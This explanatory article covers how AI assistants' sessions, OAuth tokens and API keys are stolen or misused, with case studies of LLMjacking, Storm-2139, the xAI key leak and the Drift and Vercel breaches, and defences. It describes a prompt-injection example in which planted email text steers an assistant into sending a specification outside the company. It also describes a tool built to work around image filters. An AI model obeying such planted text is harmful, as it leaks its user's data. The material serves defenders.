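# Theft of AI Identities and Sessions: Attacks on Companies' Internal AI Systems and the Defences

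## How AI tools sign in and what their credentials open

An AI identity is the account an AI tool acts under, along with that account's keys, tokens and permissions. A chatbot that only answers questions hardly needs one, but a company assistant that searches staff mail, edits files and proposes code changes needs several, because each service requires proof of identity. Anyone who controls one of these identities can use the assistant and, through it, much of what the assistant can reach.

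Companies meet this problem mostly in their internal AI systems, which are the assistants, agents and models that an organisation runs or licenses for its own staff, together with the data and tools connected to them. Many of these systems run on a vendor's computers, but they count as internal because they serve the organisation's staff. A customer-service chatbot on a public website does not count. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and services, often without a person approving each step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to take actions.

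Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can authenticate with a valid token and still not be authorized to take a particular action.

In this hypothetical example, Petra is a product manager at a pump manufacturer that licenses an assistant from an AI vendor. She wants the assistant to read her email, find specifications in the company's file storage, and look things up in the code repository, where the engineers keep the pumps' software.

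### The login and the session after it

When Petra opens the assistant, it sends her browser to the company's identity provider, the single sign-on service that checks her login and confirms to other applications who she is. She types her password, then touches a security key plugged into her laptop. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the US standards agency's guidance on digital identity, sets out three levels of login. The middle level requires two distinct factors, provided either by a single device that combines them or by a physical device together with a password or a biometric check. Petra's password is in her memory or her password manager, the security key's private key stays inside the device, and both last until someone replaces them.

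The identity provider now confirms to the assistant that Petra has authenticated, and the assistant starts a session. Its server generates a new secret called a session token, a random value that Petra's browser stores, usually as a cookie, and sends with every later click. NIST's *Session Management* describes sessions as preferable to constant logins, which push people into unsafe workarounds. It also states that cookies "are not authenticators", only short-term secrets for the length of a session.

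A second factor, however strong, protects the login but not the session that follows. Petra's security key proved that she was present when she signed in at nine o'clock. At five past nine, the server uses a cookie to identify her session and does not require the key again. If someone copies that cookie and sends it from another machine, a technique called replay, the request arrives after the only second-factor check. MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that such a cookie can open chat interfaces, agents and model management dashboards to a thief who knows neither the password nor the second-factor secret.

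How long a stolen session stays usable depends on settings that few users see. For a two-factor login, NIST recommends ending the session after 24 hours at most, or after one hour without activity. Commercial defaults can be far looser. According to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*, a session token in the company's identity service expires after 24 hours without use, or after 90 days without use if it is a persistent token, which survives a browser restart. Each use restarts this period and the token has no maximum age, so a thief who keeps using the session can keep it alive until the token is revoked. Administrators can force more frequent logins through a separate setting.

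Petra now has two sessions, one with the assistant and one with the identity provider, and NIST stresses that they end independently. If the assistant's session expires while the identity provider's is still open, the identity provider may sign her back in without asking her for anything. The identity provider's cookie is more useful to an attacker because it can start sessions in every application behind the single sign-on.

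### Connectors and OAuth grants

The assistant can talk to Petra, but to see her mail it needs a connector, a link that lets an AI tool read or act in another service. Anthropic says that on Claude's business plans, an owner first enables the connector for the organisation, and then each employee signs in to the outside service individually. Claude inherits the employee's permissions there, so if Petra cannot open a file, her assistant cannot either. Owners can restrict access further, for instance by allowing the assistant to search mail but not send it.

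When Petra clicks "Connect", a page from her mail provider asks whether the assistant may read her messages. Her approval is an OAuth grant. OAuth is the standard way of giving one application permission to act in another without handing over the password. Many AI tools make such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking them to outside services. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification lays out the exchange, which in simplified form runs like this:

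1. The assistant contacts the service without a token. The service refuses and points to its authorization server, the system that issues tokens for it.
2. The assistant opens Petra's browser at the authorization server, naming the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants there.
3. Petra approves, and the authorization server returns a code through her browser.
4. The assistant trades the code for an access token, and often a refresh token as well. It must also present a secret that it generated before step 2, so that someone who merely intercepted the code cannot redeem it.
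5. The assistant attaches the access token to every request it makes.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, compares the authorization server to a passport office, which issues a document, and the service to a bouncer, who inspects it. Some connections lack this check. Authorization remains optional in the protocol, and its first design had no authentication, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation.

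The two tokens differ mainly in how long they last. An access token lets its holder use the service for a short time. Microsoft's access tokens last a random 60 to 90 minutes by default, or up to 28 hours where the application and the service both support near-immediate revocation. A refresh token is used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* gives a default lifetime of 24 hours for applications that run entirely inside a web page and 90 days for everything else, and each use returns a new refresh token. Organisations keep access tokens short-lived because they often cannot cancel them early. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* bars its teams from extending the one-hour default for this reason, since a thief with an eight-hour token could keep using it until it expired.

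Petra's assistant runs on the vendor's servers, which make the calls to her mail, so the vendor keeps her tokens there rather than on her laptop. Whoever operates the MCP server in front of the mail service may also hold a second set. Under the protocol's rules, that operator may not pass the assistant's token on to the mail service and must obtain a separate one.

NIST warns that these access and refresh tokens may stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left. This is partly intentional, since an assistant that prepares a summary overnight has to read mail while its user sleeps. But in Microsoft's system, a token held by a server application that can securely store its own secret also stays valid when the user changes their password. If Petra suspects trouble and changes her password, her assistant can still read her mail, and so can anyone who controls the assistant's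 tokens.

An administrator can also authorise a connector for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a beta feature that does this through the identity provider, initially Okta, so that the connector works when employees first log in. Access then follows the groups the company already maintains, and a departing employee loses it quickly, but more of each employee's access also depends on a single login.

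### API keys and service accounts

Petra later writes a small script that sends customer complaints to an AI model for sorting. A script cannot touch a security key, so she creates an API key, a fixed secret that lets a program call the model at the owner's expense, and saves it in a settings file on her laptop. The key works until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date. Connectors that run on her machine can expose their credentials in a similar way. The Model Context Protocol specification directs local servers of the usual kind to take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Other software running under Petra's account can often read these settings.

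Fixed keys also weaken the rule that an assistant sees only what its user may see. A company can build a connector that sends one shared credential for everybody, and Anthropic notes that such a connector can access whatever that credential allows. If an engineer set it up with an administrator's key, Petra's assistant can access whatever an administrator can.

Some agents have no user. The pump maker runs one that reviews new code every night and signs in to the code store through a service account, an account that belongs to a program. Nobody is there to supply a second factor, so the account relies on a key in the company's cloud settings. South considers traditional service accounts insufficient for agents and points to systems that avoid permanent keys by giving each program a short-lived identity and renewing it automatically. These systems work best inside infrastructure that a single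 organisation controls and are poorly suited to agents that work across several companies' services.

### Why possession is enough

Petra's session cookie and her API key are bearer credentials, as are most access tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The service checks that the credential is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. It does not check who sent it, much as a cloakroom hands over a coat to whoever brings the ticket.

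A thief who copies a token leaves the original in place, so Petra's assistant works as before and she may not notice the theft. The thief's requests also appear legitimate to the service, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). A service can monitor sessions for sudden changes in behaviour, which NIST permits but does not require.

Designers have also limited what a stolen token can do. An access token carries a scope, the list of things it permits, and MCP rules require a server to reject any token issued for a different service. A stolen mail token should therefore be useless in the code store. Microsoft ties each refresh token to a particular user and application, and a thief who copies one from an application on a server will generally need that application's own secret as well. But a refresh token can be used to get access tokens for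 everything the user has allowed that application to reach. Despite these limits, anyone who holds a stolen access token can use it until it expires, unless it is a bound token, which works only with a private key held by the rightful device or program.

### Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

If the assistant deletes a specification from the file storage, whose name appears in the log depends on how it uses Petra's rights. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* distinguishes two arrangements. Under impersonation, the assistant receives some or all of Petra's rights and is indistinguishable from her wherever those rights apply. Under delegation, it keeps its own identity and is understood to be acting for her. A delegated token typically names both Petra, whose rights are in use, and the assistant using them.

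The issuer can limit impersonation to certain actions, a short period or even a single use. But impersonation leaves no record of who acted. South writes that services today often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest case, because they click through pages in the user's own session and bypass OAuth's permission system. If an investigator at the pump maker found Petra's name beside the deletion, they could not tell whether Petra, her assistant or a stranger with her cookie was responsible.

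Logs may also show the wrong identity for a request if an intermediate server simply forwards the token it received. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* gives this as one reason for the protocol's ban on such forwarding. Delegation makes the logs accurate and lets a company give the agent fewer rights than its user has. It does not by itself prevent theft, since a delegated token can still be a bearer token.

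### Four ways to take over an AI identity

An attacker's simplest way in is to copy a credential. Cookies are kept in browser storage and in the computer's memory, API keys are kept in settings files, and tokens sometimes end up in a server's logs. Infostealers are malware that collects passwords, cookies, tokens and files from an infected computer. AI tools have added another way to steal cookies, which MITRE lists. When an assistant displays its output unsafely, malicious code can run in the victim's browser and take them. If Petra's laptop were infected, an attacker could steal her session with the assistant, her session with the identity provider and the API key in her script.

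Forging a credential means producing one that the owner never held or approved. Jones and Hardt list forgery among the basic threats to tokens and recommend a digital signature or a value too random to guess. If a token is properly signed, a forger must steal the signing key or find a service that checks signatures badly. An attacker can also trick the issuer into making a genuine token for the wrong party. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes one case. Suppose Petra once approved an intermediary, and her browser still carries a cookie recording her consent. When she clicks a link crafted by an attacker, the authorization server finds the cookie, skips the request for her approval, and sends the authorization code to the attacker.

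An attacker can also break into the vendor that holds the credentials. The vendor of Petra's assistant stores tokens for the mail, files and code of many employees at many companies, and a single break-in can expose all of them. The attacker doesn't need Petra's laptop, password or security key, and her employer sees requests from an application it approved. Connectors create this risk because a service that works while its users are away has to store their credentials.

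An attacker can steer an agent that already holds valid access instead of stealing its credential. This is most often done by prompt injection, where the attacker plants text in material the AI reads and the AI follows it as an instruction. Suppose Petra asks for a summary of her morning's mail, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to send the latest specification to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the mail service receives a genuine token from the usual server. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. The attack is possible because the agent has permission to use an inbox that strangers can write to. Instructions can also come from other programs on the same computer. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that such programs may be able to reach a local MCP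 server, and one that does may not need to steal a token.

Changing Petra's password would not stop an assistant steered by planted text, and neither would a bound token, because the request comes from the token's rightful holder. A rule that blocks the assistant from sending mail would stop that message, whatever the planted text asked for. Attackers can also combine routes. Someone who has copied Petra's session cookie can have her assistant search her mail, her files and the code store without holding the tokens for any of them.

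## Stolen chatbot accounts and stolen model keys, 2022 to early 2025

Thieves were stealing AI credentials before most companies had connected an AI assistant to any other system. Between 2022 and early 2025, a stolen credential usually gave whoever held it either someone's saved conversations or free use of an expensive model. Most advice from those years treats the theft as an ordinary web password leak or a cloud billing problem.

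### Infostealers and the market for their logs

Infostealer developers often rent out their malware instead of using it themselves. Raccoon, one of the best-known infostealers, cost about $200 a month. According to KrebsOnSecurity, journalist Brian Krebs's site, customers got the latest version of the malware and a web page for controlling infected computers in real time. Customers had to infect the computers themselves, often through phishing emails.

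An infostealer sends its operator everything the browser has saved, including card details and browsing history. It infects computers indiscriminately. The data from an infected computer is known as a log, and operators sell logs on criminal marketplaces. Each listing shows the computer's IP address and which websites the log has data for, so buyers looking for chatbot accounts can find them without opening thousands of files. Other buyers want bank logins, or access to a company's network for ransomware.

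Police action against Raccoon had a limited effect, as the malware was soon back in use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Federal Prison in “Raccoon Infostealer” Cybercrime Case* describes how the FBI and its Dutch and Italian partners took the existing version offline in March 2022, when Dutch authorities arrested one of its operators. A US court sentenced him to five years in prison in December 2024. The FBI put the total number of stolen credentials at more than 52 million.

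Group-IB (2023), a security company based in Singapore, found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT credentials in logs traded between June 2022 and May 2023. The Raccoon infostealer was behind most of the stolen logins. The monthly figure peaked at 26,802 in May 2023, and the Asia-Pacific region accounted for 40.5% of the total.

The count covers infected devices, and Group-IB did not say how many of the logins still worked or how many belonged to company staff. Greenberg's *Over 100k ChatGPT Credentials Found on Dark Web* gives a figure of 74 for June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the first entries were presumably accounts for OpenAI's other services. Much of the later rise probably reflects ChatGPT's growth, because malware that takes every saved password will collect more ChatGPT passwords as more people save them. The figures do not measure the trade in live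 AI sessions that developed in 2026.

Group-IB worried mainly about the chat history. ChatGPT kept conversations by default, and employees were pasting in confidential correspondence and their companies' code, so a thief who logged in could read all of it. Group-IB advised users to change their passwords regularly and turn on two-factor authentication.

That was reasonable protection against someone who had bought only a password. But the same log often contained session cookies, which let a thief bypass the second factor. Changing the password on a computer that was still infected could also give the thief the new password.

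### From a leaked key to resold access

In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described a different use for stolen AI credentials, which it named LLMjacking. The attackers wanted to run large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at someone else's expense.

The attackers first needed a key. In the case Sysdig investigated, they broke into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a common web framework, and found cloud credentials there. Others collected keys that programmers had published by accident. Permiso, another security company, found that attackers in its clients' cases almost always got in with a key exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub.

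Attackers find exposed keys quickly. *LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) describes an experiment in which the security company Entro posted working keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt to use a key came an average of 17 minutes after it was posted, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. Most of the attempts came from automated scripts.

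Attackers then checked what a stolen key was worth. Sysdig recovered a script that tested credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft services. On AWS, it sent a request that was bound to fail. The error message showed whether the key could reach a model, and the check added nothing to the bill because the model never produced an answer. The attackers also looked up usage limits and whether the account recorded its prompts. One attacker who used Entro's keys first checked how much the account was spending.

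Attackers could enable models that the account owner had never switched on. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports attempts to do this in stolen accounts, and warns that leaving a model disabled is not a security measure. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes attackers completing the form in which AWS customers explain why they need a model, or reusing the one the victim had already filed.

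To sell access, operators loaded working keys into a reverse proxy, a server that sits between customers and the AI services. The proxy forwarded each customer's prompt under one of the stolen keys and returned the answer, so the customer never saw a key. Because the operator could draw on many keys, cancelling one did not necessarily interrupt the service. Much of the trade used the same open-source program, OAI Reverse Proxy.

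Most people using the stolen access wanted role-play. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig captured in 2024 were role-playing conversations, mostly adult. One user was evidently a student working on a university project about chatbots in Russia, where AWS had restricted its services. Permiso leaked its own key as bait, with prompt recording turned on, and captured more than 75,000 successful model calls in two days. Nearly all were sexual role-play, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. Permiso did not establish who ran the service using the key.

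### What the theft cost

Sysdig's first report put the possible cost to a victim at more than $46,000 a day. This is a worst case, based on early-2024 prices for Anthropic's Claude 2 on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Providers charge by the token, which in this context means a word or a piece of one and has nothing to do with access tokens. Sysdig assumed that the thief used the full limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, around the clock, in four of Amazon's regions. It took $0.016 per 1,000 tokens as the average of the input and output prices:

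- 500,000 tokens a minute at $0.016 per 1,000 comes to $8 a minute.
- $8 a minute comes to $11,520 a day in one region.
- Four regions come to $46,080 a day.

In September 2024, Sysdig raised the figure to over $100,000 a day for accounts with newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. Both figures are the maximum charges the limits allowed, not what any victim paid.

Permiso's bill for its experiment was $3,500, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), most of it from the 75,000 calls. That is a little under five cents a call and roughly $1,750 a day, about 4% of Sysdig's original ceiling. A small company would still notice such a bill, but perhaps not until the end of the month.

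Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. Its status page showed 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens over about four and a half days. The cost shown on the page was $21,868, calculated with the cheaper input rate for every token. Sysdig recalculated it with the average of the input and output rates and got $49,596. Chat programs usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so most of the tokens were probably input, and the real cost was probably between the two figures.

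That works out at 16 to 37 cents a prompt. A customer who sends 100 prompts a day for 30 days pays the seller $30, while the owners of the stolen keys are charged roughly $500 to $1,100. A seller who paid for the models would have to charge at least sixteen times as much to break even.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft took legal action against one of these networks, which it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024 it noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to produce banned content on the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. In December it sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

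Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access at various prices; and users. The providers ran versions of the same reverse proxy that Sysdig had found. A companion program gave customers a simple page for requesting pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), this program tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts and reported when a filter had blocked one, which helped the group find ways around the filters.

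Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. But three of the seven users the complaint lists did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

How the group got the keys is only partly known. In its public announcement, Microsoft referred to credentials scraped from public sources. In its complaint, however, it said that the precise method was unknown for at least some of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

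Beyond the money involved, the theft could bring those companies under suspicion for images they had never requested. Microsoft monitors abuse by customer account and can suspend a customer's access for severe or repeated violations.

Microsoft reported that the seizure set members of the group against each other. But the wider trade continued, and Sysdig counted more than 20 proxies in a February 2025 report, published a few weeks after the lawsuit became public.

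### Caps, scanning and rotation

Most defences of this period were meant to limit the bill or shorten the life of a leaked key. A spending cap limits the bill. Suppose Petra has set a cap of $200 a month on the key in her complaint-sorting script. A thief spending at the rate Permiso measured would reach it in under three hours. The company would lose $200 instead of several thousand, but the complaint sorting would stop until somebody raised the cap or the month ended. Sysdig similarly pointed out that a thief can lock out the owner by exhausting usage limits. Billing alarms avoid that problem, but they only help if someone reads them and acts.

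Companies could also record prompts. AWS did not do this by default, and none of the victims Permiso had investigated had turned it on, so Permiso needed its own bait to see what the thieves were doing. Recording also deterred some thieves, because OAI Reverse Proxy avoided AWS keys from accounts that recorded prompts. Sysdig found in September 2024 that other thieves turned the recording off.

Secret scanning looks for keys where they should not be, especially in public code, and warns the owner. Permiso's bait key shows that scanning can work quickly but achieves little on its own. Permiso published the key on June 25, 2024. AWS detected it and warned Permiso the same day, but Permiso deliberately did nothing. On August 1, AWS detected the key again and applied a quarantine policy that blocked various risky actions but did not cover Bedrock. The role-play service began making thousands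 of calls on August 5, and AWS cut it off the next day, 42 days after the first misuse.

AWS objected that the researchers had ignored basic security practice and AWS's warnings. The objection is fair, since a company that cancelled the key after the first email would probably have lost very little, but many companies do not do this. AWS added Bedrock to the quarantine around the time Permiso published its findings in October.

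In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, reports retesting a set of leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% a year later. On a page about the same research, GitGuardian explains that teams leave keys in place because replacing them risks breaking software that customers rely on, and often nobody is sure which programs use a given key.

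AWS's quarantine still had gaps in 2026. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that 88% of the leaked credentials Truffle Security tested were still active. The 768 keys in the headline gave full control of a company's account, and the quarantine still allowed a long list of damaging actions.

Key rotation means replacing a key and cancelling the old one. Microsoft advised customers who kept using API keys to rotate them regularly, though for live systems it preferred logins through its identity service. A fixed schedule is a weak defence against theft. If a company changes its keys every 90 days, a leaked key will work for another 45 days on average, and Entro's leaked keys were under attack within minutes. Cabra recommends cancelling a key automatically as soon as a scanner finds it. Even that fails if the thief is still inside the server where the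 company stores its keys, because the thief can steal the replacement too. Sysdig also recommended temporary credentials, which expire automatically.

### The xAI key

In 2025 a technical employee at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an API key in a public GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on May 1 that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Others had names such as "grok-spacex-2024-11-04" and "tweet-rejector". GitGuardian, which had investigated the key, thought some of these had been trained further on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

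GitGuardian's scanner had found the key and emailed the employee about it on March 2. The key still worked on April 30. GitGuardian then contacted xAI's security team, which told it to file a report through the company's bug bounty programme. A few hours later, the repository was gone.

A thief who steals an ordinary key gets computing that anyone could buy, and the victim loses roughly the price of it. These models appear to have been built for work inside Musk's companies, which makes them internal AI systems, and outsiders could not buy access to them. A model trained on private data can sometimes repeat parts of it in its answers. Even the list of model names revealed something about unreleased products and about which companies xAI was building for. A spending cap would not have helped, since a few dozen well-chosen questions cost almost nothing.

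How much anyone learned from the key is unknown. Krebs reported no misuse, and Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who made the leak public, saw no sign that it exposed user or government data. GitGuardian's marketing chief warned that an attacker might tamper with the models or plant malicious code, but Krebs described only the ability to send the models questions. xAI did not comment. In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, the US government cost-cutting body associated with Musk, had accidentally published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models.

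## Tokens held by outside AI vendors: Salesloft Drift in 2025 and Vercel in 2026

In August 2025, attackers who had broken into the AI vendor Salesloft Drift used the OAuth tokens it kept for its customers to read those customers' records. Earlier thefts of model keys had mostly cost the keys' owners money, but these tokens gave access to support tickets and mailboxes. In a second case, in 2026, stolen tokens gave attackers access to the internal systems of Vercel, a large hosting company.

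A vendor usually keeps such tokens in a database on its own servers. Each entry holds one customer's access and refresh tokens for one service. The vendor can encrypt the database, but its software has to decrypt a token before using it, so an attacker who controls that software can usually decrypt the tokens too.

A break-in at the vendor also gets around one of OAuth's protections. A thief generally needs the application's own secret to use a stolen refresh token, and the vendor holds both.

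The access a token gives depends on who granted it. A company-wide connection often signs in through one integration account that can read records from the whole organisation, while a personal connection opens one employee's mail and files. The attackers in the Drift case mainly used company-wide connections, but those at Vercel needed only one employee's token.

### The Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their public websites. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Drift sends the details of promising visitors to Salesforce, where many companies keep their records of customers, sales and support requests. This connection gave access to records meant only for staff, even though a chatbot on a public website is not an internal AI system.

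Google's threat intelligence group published the main account of the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It calls the attackers UNC6395, a label for a group that Google has not identified. From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, the attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems, which did not require any flaw in Salesforce itself. They counted the records, exported large volumes, and then searched the exported text for secrets such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judged that the attackers' main purpose was to collect these credentials.

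Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift on its website. According to its timeline of the attack (Cloudflare, 2025), the attackers first entered its Salesforce system late on August 12. Over the next few days they listed the kinds of records it held, studied how staff handled support cases, and checked how much data they could request at once. On August 17 they switched servers and exported the text of the support cases in a little over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

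The stolen support cases included whatever customers had typed to the staff, including keys and passwords that some had pasted in. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. A company that had never used Drift could therefore have a credential stolen because it had once sent one to a supplier's help desk.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that Google later knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* gives the same number but omits "potentially". The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Many victims probably said nothing publicly, but the larger figure may also include companies where the attackers had a token but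 got no data.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which closed the Salesforce route, but only after the last known export. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift because of a "security issue" but did not say that anyone had already stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on August 23, six days after the export.

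Salesloft also wrongly said at first that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues added that the attackers had used tokens for another integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on August 9. Workspace is Google's mail and file service for organisations. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers had taken tokens for services including Slack, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and OpenAI. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched but Drift Email had exposed one mailbox.

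Cleaning up was easier for OAuth connections than for API keys. Salesloft changed the secrets that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens in one step. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke the key themselves in each outside service. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16. Salesforce restored its link with Salesloft's main product that month but kept Drift disabled, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

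### How the attackers reached the token store

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to find out how the attackers had got in. According to a security notice on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

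Mandiant's final summary dates the start of the intrusion to March 22, about four and a half months before the first known exports. According to the summary, the attackers used GitHub personal access tokens, a kind of API key, to look for secrets, and copied some that Salesloft kept in environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. The attackers probably used the copied secrets to get into the AWS environment, although the summary does not state this. Salesloft has not explained how the attackers first got into the GitHub account.

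The summary's end date is September 5, sixteen days after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens, so suspicious activity at the vendor apparently continued after customers had reason to think the problem was over. A customer who reconnected Drift on August 20, as Salesloft asked, gave a new token to a company that had not finished removing the intruder.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. On April 19, 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had reached some of its internal systems through Context.ai, a small AI company. Vercel (2026) updated its bulletin during the investigation and closed the incident on October 16.

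Context.ai launched AI Office Suite in June 2025. Anyone could sign up to work with AI agents on presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could let the agents act in other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

The two companies' statements together give this sequence:

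1. In March 2026, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment. It concluded in April that the intruder had also "likely" taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users of AI Office Suite.
2. The attacker appears to have used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, and took over the employee's account there.
3. That account led to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and from there to an internal Vercel environment.
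4. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables that Vercel's customers had stored on the platform.

Vercel's customers could mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back after it was saved. Vercel has no evidence that the attacker obtained any sensitive variables. Variables were not marked sensitive by default. Unmarked variables were encrypted in storage, but anyone with enough access could display them as plain text.

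Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, often including AI model keys, so a company with 50 projects could keep 500 to 1,500 variables on the platform. Trend Micro also reports one customer's account that OpenAI sent a warning about a leaked key on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement, and that the key had been stored only on Vercel. If the account is right, the stolen keys were already circulating by then, but it does not show that Vercel knew.

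Vercel has not said how many customers lost data. It first referred to a limited subset of customers, then found a few more accounts. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* reports that Vercel and its partners searched nearly a petabyte of logs and also found customer accounts that other attackers seem to have entered separately. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that someone was spreading malware to collect keys for Vercel and other providers, and that whoever obtained a key quickly listed the readable variables.

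### What Hudson Rock inferred

Neither company has said how the attacker got into Context.ai. The usual explanation comes from Hudson Rock, a security company that collects infostealer logs and sells services based on them. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* describes a log from February 2026, when an infostealer called Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The browser history showed that the user had searched for and downloaded cheats for the online game Roblox. The stolen credentials included a Google Workspace login and keys or logins for several developer services.

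Hudson Rock called it "highly probable" that the attacker had used this infection to enter Context.ai, because its database contained no other infection at the company. The log is good evidence of the infection but weaker evidence that the attacker used it to get in, since Hudson Rock does not see every infection and the attacker could have used phishing or a leaked key instead. Still, the timing fits, and nobody has published a better explanation.

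Later accounts often treat the inference as settled. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement does not mention an infostealer.

Trend Micro also changed its start date for the attack. It first gave June 2024, which would have meant the attacker had access for 22 months. On April 21 it corrected this to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure. Even the February date depends on Hudson Rock's explanation, because the earliest date in Context.ai's own account is March.

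The seller's identity is also unclear. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, offered the data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Austin Larsen, lead author on Google's Drift report, thought the seller was probably an imposter.

### A tool the employer had not bought

Context.ai stressed that Vercel was not its customer and said that Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" an employee to grant such broad access to the company's Workspace. CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* noted that each company partly blamed the other. Both criticisms had merit, since Context.ai lost the token and Vercel's settings had let an employee create it.

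An employer normally examines a supplier before signing a contract, and the contract may require the supplier to report a breach. Here, an employee could give the vendor lasting access to company data by clicking through a consent page. According to The Hacker News (2026), it is unclear whether Vercel had approved the tool or it was shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their IT department's approval. In March, Context.ai informed one customer it had identified as affected. Context.ai learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied.

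Context.ai says it closed the AWS environment in March and shut the product down. That stops further theft from the database, but Google will keep accepting a copied token until it expires or somebody revokes it. To revoke it, Vercel would have had to find the connection in its own Workspace settings.

Administrators can see and restrict these connections. Suppose Petra, the product manager at the pump manufacturer, tries to connect a slide-making agent to her work account. If her employer lets her approve any access the agent requests, she could repeat what happened at Vercel. To prevent this, her employer could allow her only to sign in, which gives the agent her name and email address but no access to her files, or block the connection until someone has reviewed the vendor.

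Trend Micro recommends treating every connected application as a supplier by reviewing it before approval, monitoring it afterwards and renewing the approval periodically. This takes staff time, and if Petra waits three weeks for an answer, she may upload the files to a personal account instead. The files would still leave the company, but the vendor would not have a lasting connection to everything else in her work account.

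### Where each attack could have failed

Both attacks went through the same five steps, though the Drift attackers hardly needed the fourth.

| Step | Drift, 2025 | Vercel, 2026 | Control most likely to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
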